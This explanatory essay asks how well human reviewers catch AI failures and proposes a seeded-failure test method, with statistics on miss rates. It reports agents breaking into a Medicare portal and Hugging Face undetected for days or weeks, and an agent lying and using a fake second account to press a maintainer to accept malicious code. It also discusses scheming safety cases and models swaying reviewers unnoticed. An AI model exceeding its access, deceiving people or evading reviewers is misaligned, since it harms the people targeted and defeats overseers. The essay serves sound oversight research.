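An older case from health insurance shows how cursory a required human review can be. In 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, a large American insurer. A fairly simple Cigna program compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. If the two didn't match, the program sent the claim to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records.

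At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. According to a follow-up article on the website of PNHP, a physicians' group, Cigna allowed its doctors four minutes for a different task, deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, and some complained that this was too little time to do it well. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours.

A long review is weak evidence of a careful one, but nobody can weigh a patient's history in 1.2 seconds.

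Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the decisions came after treatment, so they affected who paid, not whether the patient got care. Patients filed a class action in California, arguing that the 1.2-second average was evidence that Cigna did not assess claims individually, according to Akin Gump's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* (2023).

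Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, so appeals would have revealed few of its mistakes. Suppose 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong. If 5 percent of those patients appealed and all of them won, Cigna would see 1,500 errors, and its doctors would appear to be right 99.5 percent of the time when the true figure was 90 percent. Appeals can also fail when the patient is right. A second Cigna doctor rejected the first appeal of one patient, himself a doctor, who won only when an outside reviewer examined the case, seven months after his blood test.

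### Twice as many code changes to review

Software companies keep much better records of review, because programmers normally submit each change as a pull request that a colleague can comment on, approve or reject. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

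| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, though He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. The company's pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

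The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. A reviewer can read good code carefully and approve it without comment. But if the new pull requests had as many faults as the old ones, reviewers were commenting on a smaller share of those faults.

Reviewers do not seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Human review declined across the company, and late in the study the company began letting AI approve some pull requests by itself.

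Data from other organizations are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. This suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for most of it.

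*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that work from all five agents it studied merged faster than human work, though work from four of them also drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in another sample of open-source projects, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Outside contributors who used AI got less scrutiny than the projects' core members, even though there is more reason to check the work of unfamiliar contributors.

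### What a flat revert rate can show

Programmers can revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble after it has been merged. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while human review decreased, and the share that were merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent. A manager could easily conclude from these figures that the lost review had not mattered.

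But a revert happens only if somebody finds the defect and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it:

revert rate = share of merged changes with a defect × share of defects found × share of found defects that programmers revert.

If 4 percent of changes have a defect, and programmers find half of the defects and revert half of those they find, the revert rate is 1 percent. Suppose weaker review then doubles the share of defective changes to 8 percent, but programmers find only a quarter of the defects because fewer of them have read the code. If they still revert half of those they find, the revert rate stays at 1 percent, while the share of changes with an undiscovered defect rises from 2 percent to 6 percent. With three times as many changes, the product would contain nine times as many undiscovered defects.

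The flat revert rate is better evidence about defects that cause obvious trouble within days, because someone usually notices those no matter who reviewed the change. If human reviewers' comments had been preventing many of these defects, reverts should have risen when the share of pull requests with comments fell by almost half. They didn't. The automated reviewers may have caught these defects instead, human reviewers may never have caught many, or the AI-written code may have contained fewer.

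The researchers also looked for signs of repair work. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell from the company's data whether the bugs were old or new. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular.

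He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it, and code that nobody understands may become a problem only when somebody has to change it.

### Why a 97 percent approval rate is ambiguous

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company took this as a sign that many users were clicking without reading. It had already called this problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

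The approval rate alone does not prove this. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which the user should refuse. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97 percent of requests and has a miss rate of zero. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97 percent, but on average stops only about one of the 30 bad requests, a miss rate of about 97 percent.

Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting a task, so they don't approve everything. But a user may reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because they spotted a danger.

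The 97 percent figure also leaves out the people who supervise least. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off, so they produced no approvals to count. About 62 percent of users had at some point turned the requests off or told Claude Code to stop asking about terminal commands.

Anthropic tested the attention of 1,053 paid testers by changing the text of one permission request partway through each session to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests, a decline that resembles the vigilance decrement in laboratory studies.

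An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6 percent. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116.

The testers had less to lose than a programmer working on a real project, so actual users may do better. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, and people would probably miss subtle ones more often. Anthropic also published the results to support making the classifier the default for most subscribers. Its data from real use also suggest that the classifier works better than manual approval, but this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user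 hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. However, users chose their mode and may have chosen differently for risky tasks.

### From approving each step to interrupting

Experienced users tend to stop approving every step. In an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share rose above 40 percent among users with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki, while the rate of user interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 percent.

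Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted more during complex tasks and when something seemed unusual. They may have been dividing their attention sensibly, since a person who stops reading routine requests has more time for the steps that matter. There are also more mundane explanations. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Claude Code also asked about every action by default, so some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their taste, as Anthropic acknowledged in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

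Interrupting an agent is also harder than refusing it permission. When an agent requests permission, it prompts the user to look and waits for an answer. To interrupt, the user has to notice the problem unprompted while the agent keeps working. The median stretch of work lasted 45 seconds, so a user who checked after a minute would be too late in more than half of cases. The longest stretches exceeded 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

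### How long unauthorized actions went unnoticed

Several incidents in 2026 show roughly how quickly people discovered that an agent had gone where it shouldn't. All happened during tests run by developers or governments, often with some safeguards turned off.

| Where the agents went | When | Who discovered it | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | OpenAI, on August 11 | 54 days |
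| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20 | 9 days |
| Several people and organizations online | July 25–28 | The UK's AI Security Institute, on July 28 | 3 days |

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent got into a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found this almost eight weeks later while reviewing old test and training runs, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The company said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

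OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia noticed the message. Staff confirmed the weakness on September 15, 89 days after the agent had used it.

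Services Australia had not detected the intrusion either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Quick, skilled staff at either organization would not have helped much, because apparently nothing prompted them to look.

Hugging Face found out about the July attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on July 16, and OpenAI established four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI afterwards adopted an alert rule with a 30-minute target, which would greatly shorten both delays if the company can meet it.

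The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, was faster. Its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and an investigation began within an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Cyber Daily quotes AISI's finding that agents had taken unauthorized action in 10 of 122 runs. However, the activity had started three days before staff noticed it, and they detected it from the amount of data moving, not by reading what the agents were doing. AISI also had far fewer runs to watch than OpenAI, whose retrospective review covered billions.

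### The maintainer who said no

One of AISI's agents tried to get malicious code into myNetwork, an open-source network scanner, by submitting a pull request. The code could do no harm unless the program's maintainer accepted it. The maintainer refused, but someone else had spotted the danger.

NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters report, describes how Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malicious code while looking for projects to improve his résumé and posted a warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless, then used a second account, posing as a German engineer, to agree with itself and press the maintainer to accept the code. Demir said the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked his suspicion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by the warning. The maintainer rejected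 the code "for security reasons".

Human review succeeded here, and it depended on conditions that the Medicare case lacked. Anyone could read the code, and nothing happened until a person approved it, so Demir had time to doubt himself and check again. The maintainer also had a specific warning to consider. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether the maintainer would have refused without Demir, who was there by chance.

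The agent's second account shows that adding reviewers does not always make a process safer. The maintainer saw what looked like two people vouching for the code and one objecting, but the same agent was behind both supporting accounts, so counting opinions would have produced the wrong answer.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), AISI said that none of the agents' attempts succeeded and that it knew of no real-world harm. Some attempts may have failed because the agent made a mistake or a technical barrier blocked it, so this result does not show that people stopped them all.

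### Failures that leave no record

The public knows about most of these failures because the organizations responsible chose to disclose them. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and OpenAI disclosed further incidents on the same day in August. Disclosing embarrassing incidents makes an organization more credible, but outsiders still can't tell how many it left out. The Cigna figures came from internal records that reporters obtained, and Cigna disputed what the figures meant. The software company that gave He and colleagues its data took no part in the analysis, but it remained anonymous, and other researchers can't examine the data.

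Even a completely honest organization will underestimate its delays, because it can measure them only for the failures it has found. Suppose ten agents each do something unauthorized on the same day. A month later, the company has found four of the incidents, after an average of 10 days. The other six have already gone unnoticed for 30 days, so the true average is at least

(4 × 10 + 6 × 30) / 10 = 22 days,

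and it keeps rising until somebody finds them. OpenAI could discover the Medicare intrusion after 54 days only because it still had records of the run.

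## How to test a claim that a person will catch an AI failure

If you can't tell from a company's records how often its reviewers miss failures, a tester can place known faults, called seeded failures, in the reviewers' normal work without warning. The share of seeded failures that the reviewers let through is an estimate of their miss rate.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for decades, using threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), screeners get a message when they report the false item, when they fail to report it within a set time, and when they report a threat in an image to which the software had added nothing.

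Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion by the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote about radar operators and industrial inspectors. Britain now regulates the use of threat image projection for cabin baggage, according to QinetiQ's page *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. QinetiQ is a contractor that has supported the program for more than 20 years.

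One early use closely resembles the review of AI output. The CTX 5000 automatically scans checked baggage for explosives, and screeners must decide which of its alarms are real. Maguire and Dunn wrote a plan for the FAA to test whether projecting false threats improved and maintained screeners' detection of homemade bombs on this machine. Like the FAA, AI developers should not assume that the method works.

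The detection rates can overstate how well screeners would catch a real bomb. According to *Threat Image Projection*, an information sheet from the manufacturer Rapiscan, a supervisor can change how often false items appear, how long screeners have to decide and which kinds of threat the software shows. A supervisor could therefore improve a poor score by choosing easier items. False items are also far more common than real bombs, and people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. A good score may no longer apply if the airport turns the software off, because it was measured while screeners regularly saw false threats.

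Even so, the measurements can help answer questions that rules don't answer. The European Union lets screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, to keep their performance from declining. But little is known about how performance changes over time, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

### Full crews in nuclear control rooms

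Baggage screeners repeat one kind of decision, but nuclear operators work in teams on problems that develop over hours, so the nuclear industry tests whole crews in a simulator. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711; O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out how NRC staff should review such tests.

Several of the NRC's criteria would transfer easily to AI review:

- The people who run the test may work for the same company as the designers, but must never have been on the design team.
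- The participants should be licensed operators, not engineers or trainers. The company should not choose crews because they perform well or have extra experience.
- The scenarios should not favor textbook accidents or cases in which everyone expects success. They should include heavy workloads, fatigue and a sudden burst of signals after a quiet period.
- Participants should get normal training, but no practice on the test scenarios.
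- The company should decide in advance which results count as a failure, and fix the causes of any failure before it accepts the design.

In one of the NRC's examples, which resembles Three Mile Island, a tube leaks inside a steam generator while the radiation monitors that would normally reveal the leak are broken. The remaining signs are small changes in pressure and water level, which have other plausible explanations. A test that includes such a case can reveal a mistaken diagnosis that an ordinary drill would not.

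The NRC also tells companies to allow a margin of error, because performance may vary more in real use than in the test, and to document the test's limitations. It notes, for example, that a simulator may lack the conflict between safety and production. This also matters for people who review AI output, because a reviewer with a daily quota may behave differently from one who has set aside an afternoon for an experiment.

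Crew tests are usually too small to measure a low miss rate. For tests of new aircraft equipment, GAMA recommends three to five crews, including the certification authority's. If all five succeed, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45 percent. Many people who review AI output make hundreds of decisions a week, so a company can often collect enough results for a much better estimate.

### Reviewers in AI safety cases

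AI safety cases have begun to include human review, but some of the evidence is thin. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued in part that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing such harm, so a model would need to be as stealthy as those employees.

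Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had not specified who the reviewers were, what they could approve, how quickly they could intervene or how they would shut the model down. They also found no real evidence that ordinary oversight is as effective as DeepMind assumed. As a counterexample that involved no concealment, they cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty software sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes.

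In DeepMind's defense, it published its reasoning, and Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether it had used the safety case to approve the model or only as research. A company needs to specify the names and response times if it relies on the argument to release a model, though a research paper can leave them open.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues offer reusable templates for such arguments in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). Their main example is a government system for scoring suppliers' bids, in which an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers. On 200 made-up bids, the AI and a person disagreed 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent for two people. In the safety case, they conclude that the new process is at least as consistent as the old one.

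Agreement between the person's score and the AI's is reasonable evidence of consistency, since no one knows the correct score for a bid, but it is not evidence that the person will catch the AI's errors. If both give a bad bid the same high score, that counts as a success in the test. In actual use, the person also sees the AI's assessment and reasons, which could increase agreement simply by persuading them. To measure how often people catch errors, the government would need to plant some bids with a definite fault, such as a missing legal document.

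*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but provide little of it. It recommends minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions, access to the original evidence, and fixed failure thresholds at which a company stops or reverses a release. A seeded-failure test can show whether a review budget is large enough and whether a threshold has been crossed.

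### A test procedure

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to prepare payments to suppliers, and a reviewer approves each one. The agent sometimes accepts an invoice on which a fraudster has replaced the supplier's bank account number. This happens in about 1 payment in 1,000, and the company can tolerate losing money this way in 1 payment in 100,000. The reviewers may therefore miss no more than

(1 / 100,000) / (1 / 1,000) = 1 percent

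of the altered invoices. The company could test this claim as follows:

1. **State the claim.** The failure is a payment to an altered account. The signal is a mismatch between the invoice and the supplier's record, which the reviewer can open. The available time ends when the bank releases the day's payments at 5 p.m. The required miss rate is 1 percent.
2. **Choose the reviewers and keep their workload normal.** The company tests everyone who does the job, or a random selection, at their usual quota. The sample should include new employees and people at the end of a shift.
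3. **Prepare the failures.** Someone outside the development team alters copies of real invoices in several ways, some crude and some subtle. The payment system must block these payments even if a reviewer approves them.
4. **Insert them without warning.** They should appear about as often as real failures, or as close to that rate as the company can afford.
5. **Record each step.** The company notes whether the reviewer noticed the mismatch, understood it, stopped the payment and did so before 5 p.m. It also counts good payments that reviewers stopped.
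6. **Set the limits in advance.** The company writes down which result supports the claim and which result removes it from the safety case.
7. **Repeat the test in service.** The company keeps seeding failures every month and runs the full test again after a change to the agent, the screen, the workload or the training.

Step 5 counts wrongly stopped payments because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would pass with a miss rate of zero, despite being useless. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise says that oversight should reduce both the risks from the AI and the risks that people introduce by intervening.

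GAMA's advice on choosing pilots is a useful model for step 2. It suggests including some pilots with about the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and others with more than 3,000. A company that tested only its best reviewers would repeat Boeing's mistake of using test pilots to represent airline crews.

Step 7 is especially important for AI because, as Lee and colleagues point out, many applications depend on another company's language model, which can change without notice. A reviewer who has learned to spot the old model's mistakes may miss those the new one makes. Lee and colleagues' template for updates calls for continuous measurements with alert thresholds and a record of each new approval.

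### Nine misses in 60

Suppose the company seeds 60 altered invoices and the reviewers miss nine. The estimated miss rate is 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 27 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of nine or more misses would be about 1 in 100 million, so the claim is false for these reviewers and these failures.

At a 15 percent miss rate, about 1 payment in 6,700 goes to a fraudster. At the top of the interval, the figure is 1 in 3,700, which is 27 times the rate the company can tolerate.

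The record of each step shows what to fix. The nine misses might break down like this:

| What happened | Misses | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer never opened the supplier's record | 5 | Detection |
| Reviewer saw the mismatch but took it for a routine change of bank | 2 | Diagnosis |
| Reviewer asked a colleague and the payment left before the answer came | 2 | Action in time |

Putting both account numbers on the same screen might prevent the first five misses. It would probably do little about the last two, which need a rule that doubtful payments be put on hold.

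Once the company has made these changes, it needs a new test with many more failures. Catching all 60 would not have been enough, because a perfect score in 60 trials is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 5 percent. If the true miss rate is 1 percent, the reviewers catch each failure with probability 0.99, and the chance that they catch *n* in a row is

0.99ⁿ.

To support the claim at 95 percent confidence, the company needs a result that would happen less than 5 percent of the time if the miss rate were 1 percent or higher. So it needs

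0.99ⁿ < 0.05, or *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

Showing with 95% confidence that a person misses fewer than 1% of AI failures requires 299 seeded failures without a miss. In general, *n* seeded failures without a miss support, at the same confidence, a claim that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*.

One slip by one reviewer would fail this test, so the company may prefer a longer test that allows a few:

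| Misses allowed | Seeded failures needed to support 1% | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Reviewers whose true miss rate is exactly 1 percent would fail each of these tests about 95 percent of the time. A company that expects to pass therefore needs reviewers whose true miss rate is considerably lower than the rate it claims.

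These figures also assume that the results are independent, but reviewers differ. If 12 people each get 25 seeded failures, the test has sampled only 12 people. A standard correction is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *m* is the number of failures per reviewer and *r* measures how similar each reviewer's results are. If *r* is 0.05, the 300 failures carry about as much information as 136 independent ones. A test without a miss would then support a rate of about 2.2 percent, not 1 percent. More reviewers with fewer failures each would give a better estimate.

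For the monthly checks, the company could seed 100 failures and withdraw the claim after four misses. If the true miss rate is still 1 percent, the company will withdraw the claim by chance in only about 2 percent of months. If the rate has risen to 10 percent, one month's check will detect the rise more than 99 percent of the time. If it has risen to 5 percent, the chance of detection is about 74 percent each month.

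Withdrawing the claim must automatically trigger a response, such as pausing payments to changed accounts until the company has found the cause and the reviewers have passed the test again. Otherwise, managers may explain away a month of poor results.

### When the AI's errors look right

Multiplying the AI's error rate by the reviewer's miss rate gives the rate of uncaught errors only if the miss rate was measured on errors the AI makes. The same things may mislead both the AI and the reviewer. For example, a fraudulent invoice that looks genuine can lead an agent to pay it and the reviewer to approve the payment.

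Suppose the agent accepts 100 altered invoices in 100,000 payments. Eighty are crude, and reviewers miss 5 percent of them. The other 20 come with a convincing letter about a new bank account, and reviewers miss 60 percent. The reviewers therefore miss 4 crude invoices and 12 convincing ones, or 16 percent overall. A company that tested its reviewers with only crude invoices would measure a 5 percent miss rate and expect 5 losses instead of 16.

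The error grows when the agent improves. Suppose a new version rejects nine-tenths of the crude invoices by itself but none of the convincing ones. The reviewers now face 8 crude and 20 convincing failures, and miss about 12.4 of the 28. Their miss rate rises from 16 to 44 percent, although they are as skilled and careful as before. If the company multiplied the 28 failures by its old 5 percent miss rate, it would expect 1.4 losses, about one-ninth of the true figure.

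In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, the dangerous commands that fooled the automatic classifier were apparently also harder for people to catch.

Barrett and colleagues also warn that many copies of an AI model can all make the same mistake because they share the same internal settings. A reviewer who misunderstands a plausible error once may then approve it in the work of a hundred copies, whereas a hundred employees who each made a different error would give reviewers a hundred separate chances to notice that something is wrong.

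A company can reduce the problem by building its seeded failures from errors the AI has actually made, including those that reviewers approved and someone discovered later. It should report a miss rate for each kind of failure. If it knows how common each kind is, it can calculate an average miss rate weighted by frequency. Otherwise, it should use the highest rate.

The company can also check a random sample of approved outputs with a slower, more reliable method, such as phoning suppliers on a number already on file. This finds errors that no one thought to seed. When errors are rare, finding one can take many checks, since 1,000 approved payments might contain none. The company could therefore concentrate on payments to recently changed accounts.

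### The cost of testing

A test with 300 seeded failures takes 50 working days if 12 reviewers each handle 100 payments a day and 1 payment in 200 is a seeded failure. At five minutes each, the extra payments take a total of 25 hours of the reviewers' time, which is a small amount for a company that relies on them to prevent fraud.

At 1 in 200, altered invoices are several times as common as in ordinary work, so the reviewers may do better than usual. A test at the true rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 250 working days, about a year. A sensible compromise is to run most of the test at the higher rate and a smaller part at the true rate, to see whether the reviewers miss a larger share when altered invoices are rarer.

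For some jobs, 300 trials are impossible. OpenAI, for example, can hardly stage hundreds of realistic break-ins to test the staff who answer its security alerts. But it could run 30 drills, and if staff responded correctly in all of them, the result would support a claim that their miss rate is at most about 10 percent.

The cost of testing therefore depends mostly on the miss rate being claimed. Reviewers must catch 29 failures without a miss to support a rate of 10 percent, and 14 to support 20 percent. A company that finds it too expensive to support a rate of 1 percent can claim a higher one and rely more on other protections.

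### Reviewers who expect the test

Employees will learn that some failures are seeded, and telling them so in general terms is fairer. If this makes them more careful with everything, the improvement is real for as long as the seeding continues. But they may learn to recognize the seeded failures, for example if every false invoice comes from the same few suppliers. The miss rate on seeded failures would then fall, while as much real fraud got through as before.

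Testers can check whether seeded failures are realistic enough by comparing how often reviewers catch them with how often they catch the real failures that the company discovers later. If reviewers catch 98 percent of the seeded failures and 60 percent of the real ones, the seeded failures are too easy or too recognizable. Testers should also replace the seeded failures regularly and keep reviewers from learning which outputs were tests until they have responded. Otherwise a reviewer may notice a real failure and dismiss it as another test.

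Frequent tests can also do harm. GAMA warns that pilots who face one demanding failure after another may tire, lose confidence, or learn a response that would be wrong in another aircraft. A reviewer who fears punishment for each miss may start rejecting good outputs. Individual scores are also a poor basis for punishment because they can be very imprecise. Someone who misses 2 of 10 seeded failures could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

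### Failures nobody foresaw

The test supports a claim only about the kinds of failure it included, and a tester can't seed a failure that nobody has imagined. A safety case should name the kinds tested and give the reviewers no numerical credit for catching others, even though they will probably catch some.

The company can still learn something about how reviewers handle surprises by asking outsiders to invent failures that neither the developers nor the reviewers have seen. It can then compare how often reviewers miss these with how often they miss familiar ones. If they do much worse on the unfamiliar failures, as Casner's pilots did with unfamiliar emergencies, the company should assume they would do at least as badly with one that nobody foresaw.

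Reviewers can also have a response that doesn't depend on understanding the problem, as nuclear operators do with symptom-based procedures. For example, a reviewer could hold any payment that seems odd without proving fraud, and the test can measure how often reviewers hold such payments.

### Work beyond the reviewer's skill

Some AI output may be too difficult for the reviewer to judge. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind acknowledged that a model with superhuman skill in programming or cybersecurity could get past human reviewers without much stealth. A test can reveal this if the seeded failures are hard enough. If experts approve faulty programs nearly as often as correct ones, their approval gives almost no protection.

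Faults that nobody in the company would recognize are hard to find. Testers can sometimes avoid this problem by adding a fault to work they know is correct. For example, they can insert a security hole into a program, which is easier than finding one. They can also use problems whose answers take a long time to get but are certain, such as a prediction that a laboratory experiment can check.

Both methods probably make the reviewers look too good, because a fault invented by a human tester is likely to be easier for people to understand than one produced by a more skilled AI model. Testers should therefore treat the measured miss rate as a minimum. They should also let the AI argue for its wrong answer. Barrett and colleagues report that in DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time.

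If no one can establish the right answer by any method, no test can support the claim that a person will catch the AI's failures. The person may still be useful for other reasons, but the safety case should assume that they won't catch any failures.

### If the reviewers fail the test

The payment company has several options after its reviewers missed nine of 60 altered invoices. The simplest is to claim a lower catch rate. If the company assumes that reviewers miss 27 percent of altered invoices, the top of the interval, it can still meet its target as long as the agent lets through an altered invoice in no more than 1 in 27,000 payments. The agent's current rate is 1 in 1,000, so most of the work would fall to the developers, who would have to cut that rate by a factor of 27.

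Another option is to delay the action or make it reversible. The company could hold each payment to a changed account for two days while someone phones the supplier. This is much better than giving the reviewer two more days to look at the invoice, because the phone call produces new information. If the company relies on reversing bad payments instead, it should test whether it can do so in time, since a fraudster may empty the account within hours.

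The last option is an automated check, such as software that compares the account number with the supplier's record and blocks any mismatch. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and the company can test it on 3,000 altered invoices in minutes. If it misses none, the result supports a miss rate of no more than 0.1 percent for failures of those kinds. The company should test it on the same seeded failures as the reviewers, including the convincing ones, because software can fail too. For example, it may approve a payment if the fraudster has already persuaded an employee to update the supplier's record.

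Checks that use AI need care because a model that both prepares and checks the payments may fail to catch its own mistakes. Barrett and colleagues also warn that oversight is no longer an independent safeguard when AI systems help write the monitors that later oversee AI.

The company should therefore test the software and the reviewers together and count the failures that both miss. Suppose the software misses 5 of 60 failures and the reviewers miss 9. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to miss about 1.3 percent, or less than one of the 60. If both actually miss the same four, the combined miss rate is 6.7 percent, and the safety case should use that figure.
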